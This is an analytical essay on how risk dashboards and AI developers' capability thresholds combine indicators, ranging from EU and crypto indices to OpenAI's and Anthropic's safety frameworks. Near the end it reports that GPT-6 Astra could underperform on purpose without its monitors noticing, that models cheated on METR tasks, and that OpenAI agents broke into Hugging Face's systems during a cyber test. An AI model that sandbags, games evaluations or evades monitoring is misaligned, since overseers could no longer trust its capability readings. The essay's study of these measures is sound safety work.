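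The EU's Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure, which dates from 2011, uses a scoreboard with a threshold for each indicator and no composite index. A country breaches the current account threshold if its three-year average is a deficit of more than 4% of GDP or a surplus of more than 6%. But the law forbids the European Commission, which publishes the scoreboard, to draw conclusions from it mechanically. The Commission's economists first judge what the breaches mean, and may then select the country for an in-depth review.

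One reason for this caution is that the thresholds come largely from the spread of past data, and the same reading can mean different things. A poorer country may run a large deficit because foreigners are paying for new factories there, or because its households are borrowing to consume. Another reason is that a false alarm does little harm if a breach leads only to a closer look.

But the closer look may not lead to action. In 2018 the European Court of Auditors criticised the Commission for never having recommended the procedure's strongest stage, which can end in fines for euro countries. By then the Commission had found excessive imbalances in several countries, in some cases for years in a row. Publishing the thresholds made the breaches visible but didn't oblige the Commission to do much about them.

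### A cryptocurrency index tested on four crises

*ASRI* (Farzulla and Maksakov, 2026) describes an index of stress in cryptocurrency markets. The index is a weighted average of four components, each scored from 0 to 100. They cover stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar (30%), liquidity in automated lending and trading systems (25%), contagion from ordinary financial markets (25%), and regulatory opacity (20%). The alert threshold is 50. If the other three components are at 39, about the index's average, the contagion score has to reach 83 to set off an alert on its own.

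Between 2021 and early 2026, the index passed 50 in the month before three of four crises: the failures of the crypto lender Celsius and the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital in June 2022, of the exchange FTX that November, and of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. It peaked at 46 in the month before the fourth, the May 2022 collapse of the stablecoin TerraUSD and its sister token Luna, which destroyed about 40 billion dollars. About 30% of the days above 50 counted as correct alarms.

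Farzulla and Maksakov attribute the miss to what the components measured. TerraUSD kept its price of one dollar until the collapse began, and the rising price of Luna, the token supporting it, hid the weakness. The historical version of the index fixed the stablecoin's price at one dollar throughout, so no aggregation rule could have detected a change in it.

They propose a new indicator of how well such a stablecoin is backed, and roughly estimate that it might have added 8 to 12 points to the stablecoin component in April 2022. They suggest this could have brought the index above the alert line. But the component has a weight of 30%, so 12 extra points would have raised the index by only 3.6, from 46 to 49.6. The average might have diluted the warning even with the new indicator. An override on that indicator could have avoided that dilution, though nobody has yet tested the indicator on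 the historical data.

Lowering the alert line would have caused many false alarms. When Farzulla and Maksakov set the line using only data from before each crisis, the index flagged all four crises. But the lines set for the first two would have kept the alarm on for 47% to 59% of the index's whole history, and only 11% to 13% of the alarm days would have been correct.

Farzulla and Maksakov also compared the index with single indicators on the same 1,402 days. They scored each by the chance that a randomly chosen day from the month before a crisis has a higher reading than a randomly chosen other day, so 50% is no better than guessing. The index scored 86.6% and its contagion component alone scored 85.1%. The VIX, a standard measure of expected swings in American share prices, scored 87.5%. With so few crises, these differences mean very little. They conclude that the index is useful for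 showing where stress comes from, and don't claim that it detects crises better than a single indicator.

An override would also have needed care. One input compares the money held in automated lending and trading systems with its highest level so far. That total peaked in late 2021, and the input then stayed at its maximum for about 85% of 2022 to 2024. A rule that raised the alarm whenever any input reached its maximum would have kept the alarm on for most of that period. Even when averaged with the other inputs, this one added about 12 points to the index. When Farzulla and Maksakov replaced it with a measure of change over 30 days, the index still detected the same three crises, but the average warning time fell from 19 days to 5.

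In February 2025, thieves took 1.5 billion dollars from the exchange Bybit, the largest theft from an exchange on record. The index stayed below 50, and no wider crisis followed. An override based on the size of a theft would have given a false alarm. But Farzulla and Maksakov acknowledge that the feature that kept the index low would also make it slow to react to a sudden theft or software attack that did spread. All four crises in their data were runs or insolvencies that spread through lenders, exchanges and stablecoins, so the data can't show how often such a shock would become a wider crisis.

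## How combined AI risk dashboards add up their indicators

Economists can check a crisis index against at least a few past crises. Severe harms from AI have been too rare and varied to test an AI risk dashboard the same way, so most of the evidence comes from the formulas and the scores they produce.

### What the dashboards rate

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which rates AI models and the companies that develop them. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) rates 135 countries on how they govern AI. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) scores the ways an AI system can fail in a particular use, such as by leaking personal data. The *AI Safety Clock*, from the Swiss business school IMD, gives one reading for the whole world, in minutes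 to midnight.

| Index | What it rates | How it combines its parts | Effect of one very bad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Risk Index | Models and developers | Averages, with the option of first taking the lowest score on each test item | Lowers an average |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Countries | Weighted average, then a deduction of up to 10% for unacceptable uses of AI | Lowers an average or triggers the deduction |
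| CORTEX | Types of failure | Weighted sum | Raises the sum by a limited amount |
| AI Safety Clock | The world | Data and expert judgement, with no published formula | Unknown |

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades companies on their safety practices and governance in its AI Safety Index, and released a new edition in summer 2026. Some proposals borrow from older industries. In May 2025, Murray proposed a "key risk indicator index" for transformational AI in the newsletter *Minimizing Uncertainty*, six days after arguing that AI risk management could learn from finance, cybersecurity and environmental protection.

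### Average and worst case in the Systemic Risk Index

The Systemic Risk Index covers the four risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts first: cyber-attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). A higher score means a safer model, whereas in most warning indices it means greater risk.

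The score includes only responses to altered versions of public benchmark prompts, because a model may have seen the originals during training. Some versions change the wording, tone or framing of a request, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. Others place the request in a simulated job, with background documents and pressure to finish a task.

Users of the dashboard can choose between two scores. The average score gives equal weight to the reworded requests and the simulated jobs. For the worst-case score, the dashboard keeps only the lowest result on each item across all its versions, and then averages those lowest results. These are the scores for six of the models:

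| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 73.7 | 53.3 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest fall of the 18 models, and Llama 3.1 8B had the largest. Llama and Qwen are level on average, but Qwen is more than 13 points ahead in the worst case.

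Switching between the average score and the worst-case score moves no model more than two places in the ranking. The choice would matter much more for an alarm. If a regulator set the threshold at 50, 16 of the 18 models would pass on the average score but only 11 on the worst-case score.

The fall from a model's average score to its worst-case score measures how much its behaviour varies between versions of the same request. A large fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model has one especially dangerous weakness. Suppose a model responds safely 90% of the time, its failures are random, and each item has five versions. The chance that all five responses are safe is $0.9^5$, or about 59%, so the worst-case score would be about 59. If the same 10% of items failed in every version, the worst-case score would be 90.

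This helps to explain the gap between Llama and Qwen. Qwen scored 80 on the reworded requests and 64 in the simulated jobs, so its weak responses came mostly in the latter. Llama scored about 72 on both. Its much lower worst-case score means it often did well on one version of an item and badly on another, and these differences cancelled out in the averages.

For deliberate misuse, the worst-case score is more relevant than the average. Somebody who wants help with a weapon can rephrase a refused request until the model answers it, and one useful answer may be enough. The average is a better measure of how often ordinary users are harmed, because they ask once and accept the answer.

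The worst-case score is also more sensitive than the average to mistakes in the test. A human rater compared 96 altered requests with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. Only half of the reworded manipulation requests the rater checked still did so. If such errors were independent, about 42% of items would have at least one faulty version among the three kinds checked. A faulty version won't always get the lowest score, but when it does, it determines the item's worst-case score, while the average also includes the scores of the other versions.

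Errors in grading have the same effect. Where a benchmark had no fixed answer key, two AI models graded the responses. Their grades matched those of human graders about as often as two humans' grades matched each other, although this check covered fewer than 100 responses.

### Where the worst case becomes an average again

The worst-case setting prevents a good result on one version of a request from offsetting a bad result on another, but this can still happen between benchmarks and between categories, because the published scores above the level of single items match plain averages. In the worst-case view, Google's models score 97.2 (A+) on HarmBench, a set of direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm. They score 24.6 (D−) on SOSBench, whose requests are specific enough for the answers to be of practical use. The average is 60.9, so Google gets a B− for CBRN.

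The overall score is then the average of the four category scores. A model that scored 80 in three categories and 5 on CBRN would get about 61 overall. The dashboard grades 5 as an F−, the lowest of its 15 grades, and 61 as a B−. Dashboard A has the same problem, with the scale reversed.

A bad result also counts for less when more benchmarks share its category. The loss-of-control score comes from a single benchmark, which therefore makes up a quarter of the overall score. Manipulation has 11 graded benchmarks, each worth about 2% of the overall score. In one of them, a model responds to human-rights scenarios twice, told first to defend individual liberty and then state authority, and it loses points if its answers differ widely. xAI's models score 0.2 out of 100 on this benchmark. Leaving this benchmark out would raise xAI's manipulation score by about four points and its overall score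 by about one.

The index could instead use the lowest category score as the overall result. The order of the nine developers would stay mostly the same, but xAI would fall behind Z.ai, and Google behind Alibaba. For seven of the nine, the overall result would be the manipulation score, because that is their lowest. The altered requests were least reliable in this category, and some of its tests are requests for opinions about political leaders or a list of role models. A score of 40 on manipulation is probably much less serious than a 40 on requests for weapons help.

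A useful override would need a separate critical threshold for each category, or even each benchmark, based on how much harm a failure could do. The dashboard's grade bands don't provide this because they are the same for every category and benchmark.

The choice of which results to grade can matter as much as the formula for combining them. The dashboard displays results from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons, but leaves them out of the grades. The scoring is reversed, so a model that knows more scores lower, and no developer's models score above 10. Including the test would cut Anthropic's CBRN score from 85.7 to about 60. An override based on WMDP would flag every developer, so it would not distinguish between them.

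There is a good case for leaving out WMDP, because it tests what a model knows about weapons, not whether it would agree to help build one. Emmerson and colleagues also exclude a test of whether models refuse legitimate security questions. Their grades need such a check, because a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on cyber-attacks. But the check has to be separate from the average, or a model's willingness to answer harmless questions would offset its willingness to help an attacker.

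Users can bring ability into the score through a slider that sets a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = s^{1-w}\,(100-c)^w$$

Here $s$ is the safety score and $c$ is the model's ability score, taken from a general intelligence index published by the firm Artificial Analysis. The formula is a weighted geometric mean. At $w = 0.5$, a model with a safety score of 90 and an ability score of 50 gets 67. A model with a safety score of 60 and an ability score of 20 gets 69, so the less safe model scores higher.

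That may be right if the second model is too weak to do much damage. A chatbot that agrees to design a weapon but can't do it is less dangerous than one that can. But general intelligence is only a rough guide to how much damage a model can do, and the formula applies the same figure to weapons, hacking and manipulation. Also, if the earlier averaging has already hidden a model's CBRN failures in its safety score, changing the slider setting won't reveal them.

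Users can find those failures by opening a category, which shows each benchmark's score and a link to its source. To see how well people understood the dashboard, Emmerson and colleagues let 21 volunteers explore it freely and then asked how far they agreed with 13 statements:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can tell whether I am seeing the average or the worst case | 17 |
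| I understand how that choice can change a company's ranking | 14 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score can't show a company is "safe" | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

The participants, a small convenience sample, reported their own understanding, and nobody tested whether it was correct. A participant could truthfully say they knew they were looking at the worst case without realising that Google's B− was an average of an A+ and a D−. A warning next to the grade, such as "one benchmark below 25", would probably help more than another setting.

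### A deduction meant to prevent offsetting

Of these indices, only the Global Index on Responsible AI was designed with a separate rule to stop good results from making up for a particular kind of bad one. Its 2026 edition scores countries from 0 to 100 in five areas, such as trust and safety, and averages the scores. Within each area, government policy counts for 60% of the score, the work of civil society organisations for 10%, and wider conditions, such as the rule of law, for 30%.

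The index then deducts points if researchers found that a government had used AI in a way that poses an unacceptable risk to rights or democracy. There are seven types, including social scoring, biometric surveillance and AI-driven disinformation, and each can count once. The final score is the raw score times a multiplier:

| Documented types of unacceptable use | Multiplier | Final score from a raw 60 |
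|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 57.6 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 55.8 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 54.6 |
| 4 or more | 0.90 | 54.0 |

Adeleke and colleagues write in the main text that the deduction ensures that such failures "are not offset by stronger performance elsewhere", but the technical annex says only that they are "not fully offset". A country with a raw score of 60 still finishes at 54 after the full deduction, ahead of a country that scores 50 and has no documented unacceptable uses. The first country would finish behind the second only if its raw score were below 55.6.

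A government could also make up for the deduction by starting new initiatives, without ending any of the uses. Each of the 17 policy indicators gives credit for up to three government initiatives, without measuring whether they work. Suppose a country with a raw score of 50 has four such uses, which lower its final score to 45. One more initiative on every indicator would raise its raw score by about 5.5 points and its final score to 49.9, almost back to 50.

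Each additional type of unacceptable use also adds a smaller deduction. The first removes 4% of the raw score, the fourth removes 1%, and a fifth would remove nothing. Because the deduction is a percentage, countries with higher scores lose more points. Four types of unacceptable use lower a raw score of 80 by eight points and a raw score of 20 by only two.

A cap would make the index work as described in the main text. For example, no country with a documented case of social scoring could finish above 40, however good its policies. But Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that they depend on public reports, which may be scarce where civil society is weak or the state restricts information. They found unacceptable uses in 35 of the 135 countries, and some of the other 100 may have hidden theirs. A strict cap could therefore rank an open country, whose own journalists had exposed such a use,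 below a secretive one.

That is a reasonable argument for a small deduction. The index could still print the number of documented uses next to the score, so that readers could see why a country finished at 54.

Elsewhere in the index, an extra document can lower a country's score. When researchers record two policy frameworks for an indicator, the index averages their scores. A binding law can earn up to 16 points and an official guideline up to 9, so a country with both on record gets at most 12.5, even though the guideline presumably doesn't weaken the law. Using the higher score would avoid this.

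An independent audit used 47 sets of rankings to test how much the results depend on such choices. Replacing the arithmetic mean of the three components with a geometric mean was among the changes that changed countries' ranks most, especially when the components also had equal weights. This was true even though the auditors softened the geometric mean by adding 50 to each component before the calculation and subtracting 50 afterwards. For example, a country with 80 for policy, 0 for civil society and 80 for wider conditions gets 72 from the index's weighted average, 68 from the softened geometric mean and 0 from the ordinary geometric mean.

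The index publishes a range of plausible ranks for each country, calculated only from versions that use arithmetic averages. The ranges show how far a country might move if the weights or scales changed, but not if strong results offset weak ones less. Adeleke and colleagues defend the arithmetic mean by arguing that responsible AI policy is new and many countries still have zeros. Multiplying by those zeros would indeed make it hard to tell early-stage countries apart. This is a good reason to use averages in a ranking, but it has little to do with whether a government's misuse of AI should trigger an alarm.

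### A critical tier that some systems can't reach

CORTEX is closer to a warning index, because its top tier, "Critical", calls for immediate action. Muhammad and colleagues sorted more than 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 types of failure. They rate each type from 0 to 5 for likelihood ($L$) and for impact ($I$), and multiply the two. With the default settings, the product becomes a severity score as follows:

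$$U = 1 - e^{-3LI/25}$$

The final score adds severity to five ratings of the system and its setting, each from 0 to 1:

$$0.35\,U + 0.15\,C + 0.15\,G + 0.10\,T + 0.10\,E + 0.15\,R$$

$C$ stands for how sensitive the use is, $G$ for the level of regulation, $T$ for technical exposure, $E$ for how widely the system is deployed, and $R$ for the risk that remains after safeguards. A score of 0.85 or more is Critical, and 0.70 to 0.84 is High.

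With the default values, no failure of a general-purpose chatbot can be rated Critical. The default ratings of the system and its setting add up to about 0.44, and severity can add at most 0.35, which gives 0.79. A failure with the highest ratings for likelihood and impact, 5 for each, scores 0.77.

In a tool that helps doctors make diagnoses, the default ratings add up to 0.56, and the same failure scores about 0.90. It makes sense for a failure in medicine to rank higher than one in a writing assistant. But a chatbot's moderate ratings keep even the worst possible failure below Critical, so a rule to act only on Critical scores would never lead to action on a chatbot.

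The likelihood rating comes largely from how often a failure appears among past incidents. A failure with a likelihood of 0 gets a severity of 0, whatever its impact, so a catastrophic harm that has not happened yet could fall in the Low tier. In the paper's results, "feedback loop abuse", with an impact of 4, gets the same severity (0.438) as "UI-induced overtrust", with an impact of 2. Multiplying likelihood by impact is a standard way to estimate expected harm, but a short record of incidents is a poor guide to how likely a new kind of failure is.

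The severity formula also works against one of its stated purposes. Muhammad and colleagues want combinations of high likelihood and high impact to "escalate disproportionately". The curve does the opposite, because it flattens towards the top:

| Likelihood × impact | Severity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

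A rise from 5 to 10 adds about six times as much severity as a rise from 20 to 25. One of the main arguments for an override is that harm grows steeply near the top of a scale. If it does, this curve understates the harm in the cases that matter most.

CORTEX also runs simulations that vary the inputs at random, and it reports a pessimistic score that only 10% of the runs exceed. For the highest-scoring failure in a chatbot, that score is 0.783, well short of Critical. Simulation can show how uncertain a score is, but each run uses the same weighted sum, so a high severity rating still can't make up for moderate ratings elsewhere.

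Organisations can change the weights, and a chatbot could reach the top tier if severity counted for much more. A more targeted fix would be to set a minimum tier for failures with the highest impact rating, regardless of the total. This would also cover dangerous failures that have rarely or never occurred.

### Dashboards based on judgement

The AI Safety Clock estimates how close the world is to harm from uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, by which IMD means highly capable systems that act without human oversight. It started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024, then moved to 26 minutes that December, 24 in February 2025 and 20 in September 2025 (IMD, 2025). A later reading is 18 minutes.

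IMD assesses AI's sophistication (how well it reasons), autonomy (how far it acts without people) and execution (what it can do in the physical world). It follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and combines this with expert opinion and an assessment of regulation. It doesn't publish weights for the three dimensions, a formula for turning them into minutes, or a rule for when one dimension alone can move the clock.

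IMD says that even a very sophisticated and autonomous system poses limited risk if it can't carry out its plans, which suggests that an average would be the wrong rule. A low reading for execution should hold the overall risk down, as a low hazard score does in the INFORM Risk Index. If sophistication were 90, autonomy 80 and execution 20, the average would be 63, the geometric mean 52 and the lowest reading 20, so people who agreed on every reading could still set the clock at very different times if they used different rules.

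IMD defends mixing data and opinion by citing research that combining independent assessments improves accuracy. That is a good argument for asking several experts about the same dimension, but it doesn't justify any particular way of combining three different dimensions. A published formula may matter less if the clock is meant to signal trends and start discussions, as IMD says it is. But without one, outsiders can't check whether a move of four minutes reflects a larger change in risk than a move of two.

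Letter grades from an expert panel can also hide a weak result. In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, no company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people. Anthropic still got a C+ overall, the highest grade of any company. A reader who saw only the overall grades would not have known that every company did badly on existential safety.

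## AI capability thresholds that act on their own

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly assess each kind of danger separately rather than averaging them. Since 2023, many have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds for different dangers. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company says it will apply stronger safeguards. Under these frameworks, a model that passes the threshold for hacking triggers the safeguards for hacking, no matter how little it knows about biology.

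### A separate threshold for each danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

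OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with its new flagship model in September 2026, rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. If these levels had been scored as 2, 1 and 0 and averaged, the result would have been 1, or High, and the additional safeguards that a Critical rating triggers during development would not have applied. Because each area has its own threshold, the low rating for self-improvement did not affect the cyber response.

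Anthropic also treats each threshold separately. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It also judged that the model was below its threshold for automating AI research and that the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions was very low. Anthropic kept the CB-1 protections despite these reassuring results, and later applied the same protections to Claude Sonnet 5.5.

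A good result can still offset a bad one inside an area. OpenAI mainly uses biological tests to set the level for biology and chemistry together, because biological weapons could do more harm. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but weak at biology might therefore stay below the threshold. OpenAI also has to combine several tests. These are Astra's results on the four tests for High:

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as successes |
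|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Specialist know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With refusals counted as successes, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High. The framework doesn't specify how many tests a model has to pass. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement, and sends a recommendation to the company's leaders. So OpenAI applies an override between areas but relies on judgement to combine the evidence within each one.

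### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed this threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, where the model takes actions as well as answering questions. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had placed a model at that level. It released Astra two days later.

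Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had included some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

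OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, without suggesting how. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

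Other evidence conflicted with this. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest. One browser and one operating system are also few for a threshold that refers to "many" systems.

There is a good reason not to let these failures offset the successes, though OpenAI could have used them to argue that Astra was only High. A model that breaks into a browser has shown that it can, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right instructions or allow enough time. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Hospital readings are different because a faulty pulse reading can be too high as easily as too low, so a normal second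 reading is reassuring. For capability tests, the highest valid result usually deserves more weight than the average.

OpenAI responded to the Critical rating mainly by restricting the dangerous ability, leaving the rest of the model widely available. It first gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with plans to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is serious. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write one with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

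### The price of acting before a breach is certain

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards 25 days before it confirmed the Critical rating. The year before, Anthropic had also acted without confirmation. The *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require ASL-3 safeguards, so the company released it with them. The argument for acting this early is that tests can miss an ability and a developer can't recall a stolen model, so a developer that waits for proof might protect the model only after harm has become possible.

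OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of the delays and computing demands involved. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. It estimated that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it.

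Only part of this resulted from uncertainty about Astra. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to a July incident that didn't involve Astra, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test. OpenAI would probably have improved its security after that incident even if Astra had been clearly below the threshold.

Users also bear some of the burden. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action, but a task running through OpenAI's API will stop. In biology, where OpenAI gives figures, the tradeoff looks favourable. Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but safely handled 99.8% of the most dangerous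 requests, up from 94.3%.

"Cannot rule out" is a vague trigger because it doesn't include a probability. Even a 2% chance of a breach can justify safeguards whose burden is small compared with the loss they would avoid. But a developer that waited until the chance was 40% could also truthfully say that it couldn't rule out a breach. Outsiders could judge the developer's caution much better if it gave a rough probability.

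The phrase also becomes less informative as models improve. Once every new model scores near the top of a test, the test can't rule anything out, so every later model counts as past the threshold. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table for this reason. A permanent alarm may still be correct, but it can't show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. Harder tests would restore that information, while averaging in scores from other areas would only hide the problem.

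### When the reading depends on the test

Astra scored 63.3% on the test of specialist know-how, well below the 80% threshold, but its adjusted score was 90%, well above it. It answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI's adjusted score also counts 16 refusals or evasive answers as correct. This is deliberately generous, since Astra might have got some of those wrong. But it got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%, and would have passed the threshold if it had done equally well on the 16. The adjusted score therefore probably puts Astra on the correct side, unless the questions it refused were much harder.

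Another measure was much more uncertain. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating by the model. METR called none of them robust. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 40 hours, whether the model crossed it would have depended on how METR scored the cheating.

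METR's three figures differ because each follows from a different decision about what counts as completing a task, not because of random error, so averaging them wouldn't help. The cheating may also be a warning sign in itself, and a time horizon can't show that.

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can figure out how unfamiliar game-like environments work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, uses to compare models, and 99.9% with a set-up that included OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model as it works.

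The standard set-up is fairer for a ranking because it treats every developer's model alike. For a danger threshold, the higher score is more relevant if users or attackers could build similar software. Under its framework, OpenAI likewise tries to measure the most dangerous abilities an attacker could get out of a model with the best tools available. The 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't test dangerous abilities, shows how far a developer could move a score without changing the model.

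Low readings can also mislead because a model might underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI based this finding mainly on tests in which it asked the model to evade the monitors, so it isn't evidence that Astra hides abilities by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its private reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could make monitoring that reasoning less reliable. Neither an override nor an average can correct for an ability that never appears in the reading. OpenAI's framework suggests using a conservative upper estimate if a model might be holding back.

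### Thresholds in words

Many capability thresholds contain no number. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

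The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, which one of the paper's authors had helped to develop. The scores also cover only what companies wrote, and a company may do more than its framework promises. But a developer that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the standard was at least partly realistic. The finding about vague wording is easy to check. For example, OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold doesn't define how many systems count as "many".

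Developers have some reason to define thresholds in words rather than numbers. A numerical threshold has to refer to a particular test, and a threshold of 90% on ExploitBench would have been of little use to OpenAI once it suspected that Astra remembered some of the answers. A description of the dangerous ability can remain useful after any single test stops being reliable. But the company then has to interpret the description, usually when it is about to release a model.

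The wording of a threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks companies' terms, describes a revision to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. On a plain reading, the new threshold is harder to reach, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

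The difference in wording could matter for models near the threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold under the earlier wording. Anthropic could have resolved this by publishing an assessment under both versions.

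The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies set their own thresholds but constrains how they do it. For each of the four main risks the code names, a company that signs must define measurable levels, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must then decide, with a safety margin, whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and it may go ahead only if they all are. One unacceptable risk is therefore enough to stop a release. The overall check can also stop a release when several moderate risks are acceptable individually but not together.

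In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the code and a Californian law on AI safety. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The law allows fines of up to a million dollars when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what counts as a violation. This could even encourage vague commitments, because a company is less likely to break a promise that it "may consider" a pause.

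### What follows a breach

A capability threshold protects people only if crossing it changes what the company does. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and under its new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's model evaluations, adds that the policy puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall risk assessments that the company regularly publishes.

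The best argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if less careful competitors take the lead. An overall assessment can also account for dangers that no threshold covers. But a competitor's progress doesn't make Anthropic's own model safer. The change also brings back compensability when the company decides how to respond, because a strong competitor can now offset a breached threshold, which good test results in other areas could not do. The promise to pause is weakest when several companies are close competitors, which is when the pressure to skip safeguards is likely to be greatest.

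OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are useful, but Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if companies judge their risks relative to one another.

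Astra also left some doubt about what OpenAI had promised. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August, it paused the work that failed its new security rules and continued the rest. It later concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, but published only a summary of the internal report supporting that conclusion. The response was substantial, but outsiders can't fully check whether it met the standard, because OpenAI had left the standard to be written later.

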